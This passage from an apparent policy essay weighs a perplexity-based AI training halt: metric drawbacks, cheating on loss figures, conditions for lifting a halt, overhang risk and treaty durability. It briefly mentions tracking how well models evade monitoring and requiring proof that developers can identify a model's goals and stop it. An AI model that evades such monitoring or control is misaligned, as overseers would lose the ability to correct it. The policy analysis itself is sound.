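Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss figures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss covers only pre-training and misses reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good answers. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit based on loss would have stopped the weaker model first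 (凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026)).

Kaplan also thinks a company could easily worsen its loss figure without weakening its model. He fears that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers potentially more dangerous. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track how capable fully trained models are, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

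Companies are also hard to compare, because each tests on its own code and splits text into fragments differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one splits the passage into 100 fragments and the other into 140, their losses per fragment are 1.0 and 0.71. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more fragments per word than OpenAI, so comparing loss per fragment would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit. Measuring loss per character on a shared test would solve this, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, believe an independent body could create such a test fairly easily.

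Larsen and colleagues are more worried about cheating. A model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity and still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. The researchers still support the proposal as a first standard that the industry could improve.

Perplexity has a more basic weakness for a halt between governments, because inspectors need access to a model to measure its loss, and a secret project will not provide it. Ability tests would be more useful for setting the compute limit. Governments could regularly test the best models trained within the limit, and lower the limit when those models came too close to a dangerous level of ability.

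### When to lift it

The case for lifting a halt depends on why governments imposed it. If they feared losing control of AI, they would want evidence that developers can identify a model's goals and can stop it. Pachocki's monitoring milestone is one possible condition, and the safety case that Scher and Thiergart describe is another. The test has to convince a rival government, so results that only one company can reproduce would not be enough. Governments might never get proof that superintelligence is safe, so requiring it could make the halt permanent.

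Nobody knows how long the research would take. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years. He would pause at once, try to negotiate with China, and resume as slowly as possible if negotiations failed. Amodei, in the essay Lifland was answering, called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. A low threshold and good inspections might be enough to keep a halt effective for a year or two. With anything like tenfold progress, a ten-year halt would also need limits on research.

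### The risk of a sudden jump

Chips and ideas pile up during a halt, and developers could use them all at once when it ends. Researchers call this stored-up potential an overhang. Suppose a halt lasts three years, during which the available chips would normally grow 2.5-fold a year. The table shows how much more effective compute developers would have for the first run afterwards:

| Other limits during the halt | Yearly growth in chips | Yearly gain from methods | Jump after three years |
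|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5× | 3× | about 420× |
| Research restricted | 2.5× | 1.5× | about 53× |
| Stock of chips frozen | none | 3× | 27× |
| Both | none | 1.5× | about 3.4× |

With tenfold progress in methods and no other limits, the jump would be more than 15,000-fold. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it would be a blunder to halt progress and then resume "in a worse position later on", probably because of such a jump. A perplexity limit has the same flaw, because companies could spend the time finding better ways to train (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

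There are few historical examples of such a jump. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* found a partial one in the land speed record. Progress stopped during the Second World War while jet engines improved in aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, which then rose very quickly for two years but did not quite return to its old trend.

The naval treaties between the world wars are closer to an AI halt, since they limited the size of warships by agreement. Commenters on the LessWrong forum version of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* debated whether the enormous American fleet of 1945 was a delayed jump. The fleet is weak evidence, because the United States would have built many ships for the war anyway. The signatories' behaviour under the limits is more instructive. American designers got more performance out of each permitted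 tonne, Britain used a loophole, Italy understated the weight of its ships, and Japan eventually left the treaties.

The rarity of past jumps is only mildly reassuring, because few technologies have attracted so much money while a rule held them back. Larsen and colleagues make a better argument for accepting the risk, which is that a jump makes a halt harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more damage than the extra time did good. They add that governments could avoid much of that damage by lifting the limits gradually. If the parties tripled the threshold every four months and tested the new models at each step, they could work through a 420-fold jump in six steps over two years. The restrictions on chips and research would have to stay in place meanwhile, or the backlog would keep growing.

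### Renewing it through changes of government

Most of the governments that agree to a ten-year halt will have been replaced before it ends. Suppose the halt can't work without fifteen particular countries, and each has a 97% chance of staying in through any four-year period. The chance that all fifteen stay is 63% after four years and 25% after twelve. The United States, for example, joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. China's leaders don't face elections like those in the United States, but new leaders there might also reconsider a promise their predecessors made.

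A halt would become harder to maintain over time. As chips and better methods accumulated, the first country to resume training would have more to gain, and if the halt worked, there would be no disaster to remind voters why it exists. Barnett lists growing dependence on AI and the influence of AI companies among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain the technology. Inference would remain legal, so those companies would still have the money to lobby for an end to the halt.

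The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, so it no longer needs a renewal vote. Governments would be reluctant to accept an indefinite AI treaty from the start, and may sign only if it has an expiry date. But if the treaty simply lapsed, every limit would disappear on the day when the backlog was largest. The negotiators could instead specify that the gradual schedule takes effect if the members fail to renew the treaty. One hostile government could then start the threshold rising but could not remove it overnight.
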